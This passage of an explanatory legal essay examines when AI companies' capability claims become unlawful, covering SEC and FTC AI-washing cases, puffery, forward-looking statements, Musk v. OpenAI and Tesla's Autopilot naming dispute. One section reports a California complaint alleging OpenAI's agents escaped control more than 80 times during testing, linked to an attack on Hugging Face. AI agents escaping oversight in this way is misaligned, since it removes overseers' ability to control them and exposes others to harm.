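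The law's wording on false statements about catastrophic risk covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. It would apply to a company that falsely claimed, perhaps to impress investors, to have built a catastrophically dangerous model. But it does not cover most milestone claims, because "we have AGI" is not by itself a statement about catastrophic risk.

The ban could also lead companies to say less. A lawyer might advise executives to avoid the subject in interviews, where nobody checks each sentence beforehand. The law limits this problem by requiring frameworks and reports, so a company cannot comply by saying nothing.

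California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

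The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law when he subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

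The complaint also shows how a company's claims about progress can later be used against it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable," citing OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. Clearly describing its models' abilities makes it harder for a company to argue later that it could not have expected what they did.

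The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, even a state with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened inside the company. Members of the public who want to check a milestone claim don't have that power.

### Cases about exaggerated AI

The main US laws used against AI washing, or overstating what a company's AI does, are much older than the technology. The SEC protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly protects customers. Their cases show what kinds of claims lead to enforcement.

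In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not built this capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor," which the SEC found to be false.

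Two cases from 2025 concerned hidden human labor. Presto Automation, a listed company, had claimed that its AI product for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC and federal prosecutors also charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers overseas were doing it. Nate was a private company, so a developer doesn't have to be listed on a stock exchange to face a fraud case.

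The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence. In 2025, the FTC also acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests.

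DoNotPay's case is the closest parallel to OpenAI's research intern, because both companies gave software a human job title. The FTC would not need a perfect definition of "lawyer" to argue that a company should test its product before using the word. OpenAI tested its agents before announcing the intern and published many of the results.

Enforcement can also change with the government. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, another target of Operation AI Comply, citing the Trump administration's AI plan. But that case was about a tool that could produce fake reviews, so the reversal is weak evidence that the FTC had lost interest in false claims about what AI can do.

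By autumn 2026 regulators were paying more attention to safety. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings. The suit concerns ChatGPT's dangers, not whether OpenAI had reached a company-defined level.

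Each AI washing case depended on a mismatch that a regulator could demonstrate between a company's claim and its product. The system did not exist, people did the work credited to AI, or the accuracy was much lower than advertised. No regulator in these cases had to decide what a disputed term like "AGI" means.

### When is an exaggeration illegal?

Three legal ideas do much of the work in such cases.

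**Materiality** is whether a statement matters to the decision at hand. In a securities case, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. The FTC treats a claim as material if it is likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them.

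**Puffery** is promotional language too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "Larkfield's AI will transform accounting" is probably puffery, while "Larkfield's AI closes a firm's monthly books with no error above $100" is a factual claim because someone can check the books.

**The protection for forward-looking statements** keeps companies from being liable just because a prediction turned out wrong. Under a 1995 federal law, investors generally cannot win a private suit over a listed company's prediction if the company labeled it as a prediction and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO, companies that do not yet file reports with the SEC, or suits brought by the SEC. Courts also apply a similar but less generous rule of their own to predictions that come with specific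 warnings.

Here is how these ideas would probably apply to three sentences that condense OpenAI's public statements.

| Sentence | Type of statement | Best defense | What would make it risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will have an automated researcher by 2028" | Prediction | The company gave warnings and believed it | Internal evidence that nobody expected to succeed |
| "We have reached our intern goal" | Claim about the present | It was true by the published definition | Test results that the company hid, or no real testing |
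| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Slogan | It is too vague to be false | A specific promise attached to it |

The prediction is probably material, because an automated researcher could be worth so much that even a modest chance of success would matter to investors. But missing the date would not make the prediction fraudulent. OpenAI was not filing reports with the SEC when it announced the goal in October 2025, so it could not use the 1995 law. It could still rely on the courts' own rule, since Jakub Pachocki warned on the livestream that the dates could be quite wrong. OpenAI's position would weaken if it learned in 2027 that the goal was out of reach and kept repeating it to investors.

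OpenAI's statement "We have reached our intern goal" carries the most legal risk because it is about something that has already happened. OpenAI's best defense is that it published a definition and the evidence. The claim would be false if the agents could never finish a research task that would take a skilled person a few days.

A statement can also mislead when every word is true. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can sue under the main federal antifraud rule over half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out, but not over pure silence. When OpenAI announced an intern, it disclosed how often people had to help. Those unflattering figures also protect it, because without them its case would have looked more like Presto's.

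"Welcome to the AGI era" is the safest of the three. Greg Brockman's more direct remark, "I do think we're there," is an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about statements in registration documents, an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, includes a false fact in it, or hides something important about its basis. Brockman described his view as personal and left the question to the reader, so any of these is difficult to show.

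OpenAI's less famous line on its user forum, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you," is probably legally riskier than the AGI slogan. It was addressed to customers, described a product they could use, and conflicted with OpenAI's own benchmark results. A court might still call it puffery, since few buyers would take "anything" literally, but a customer could disprove it by giving the model a task it fails.

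The law therefore gives companies a perverse incentive to make vague claims. Announcing a new era gives critics almost nothing to disprove, unlike a claim that names a system, a test and a pass mark. Precise claims can still be wise, since a true one is hard to attack.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided about AGI

In February 2024, Elon Musk filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He asked a California court to find that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. That finding could have changed who had the right to sell the model. Musk dropped the suit that June, before the court ruled on the question.

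Musk sued again in federal court, and the case went to trial in 2026 over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. In May the jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The result did not settle what AGI means or whether any model qualifies, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite it to support or reject a claim about AGI.

A judge who had to decide would probably start with the wording of a contract or charter and then hear expert witnesses. Under the charter's definition, the experts would have to agree on which work is economically valuable and whether a system outperforms people at most of it. The field has not agreed on a standard for this, so the court would be trying to set one.

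### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The best precedent for a dispute over a name is a 2022 case in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." Both were driver assistance features that required constant supervision, which put them at Level 2 on SAE's scale. Tesla argued that it had told customers to pay attention. The DMV's view was that a misleading name is still misleading when a disclaimer contradicts it.

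An administrative law judge found that Tesla's marketing had been misleading and proposed suspending its licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the finding but put the suspensions on hold to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving," and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars there. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licenses. Tesla also went to court to overturn the finding that its advertising was false.

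The case is encouraging for people who want to challenge an AI company's labels. It shows that a name alone can mislead even when accurate information is nearby, and this fits the research on drivers. OpenAI's careful definition of a research intern might therefore be a weaker defense before a regulator like the DMV than in a suit by investors, who are usually expected to read more of what a company publishes.

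But the DMV had advantages that a regulator of AI models would lack, most importantly an outside standard. SAE's levels specify what the driver and the system each do, so the DMV could compare a name that suggested a self-driving car with a system that needed a driver. Tesla could not avoid that comparison by writing its own definition of Level 2. OpenAI wrote its own levels and its own definition of an intern, and there is no equivalent standard for AGI.

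The DMV could also make a strong threat, because Tesla needs DMV licenses to do business in California. No agency licenses companies to sell general-purpose AI models there, so a regulator would have to win a lawsuit or negotiate a settlement. It is also much easier to explain why the name "Autopilot" matters than why "AGI era" does, because a driver who misunderstands "Autopilot" can crash.

Tesla has done better when the dispute was about predictions. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over its statements about self-driving technology, partly because some of them were about future plans. Elon Musk had been predicting fully self-driving cars for years. The law gives companies much more leeway for predictions about cars that don't exist yet than for names that describe cars customers can already buy.

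Even in the successful case, the DMV took more than three years to get from accusation to decision, and Tesla kept selling cars with the disputed features throughout. OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era" a little over two years after announcing its five levels, so a regulator moving at the DMV's pace would have ruled on the labels after the company had replaced them.
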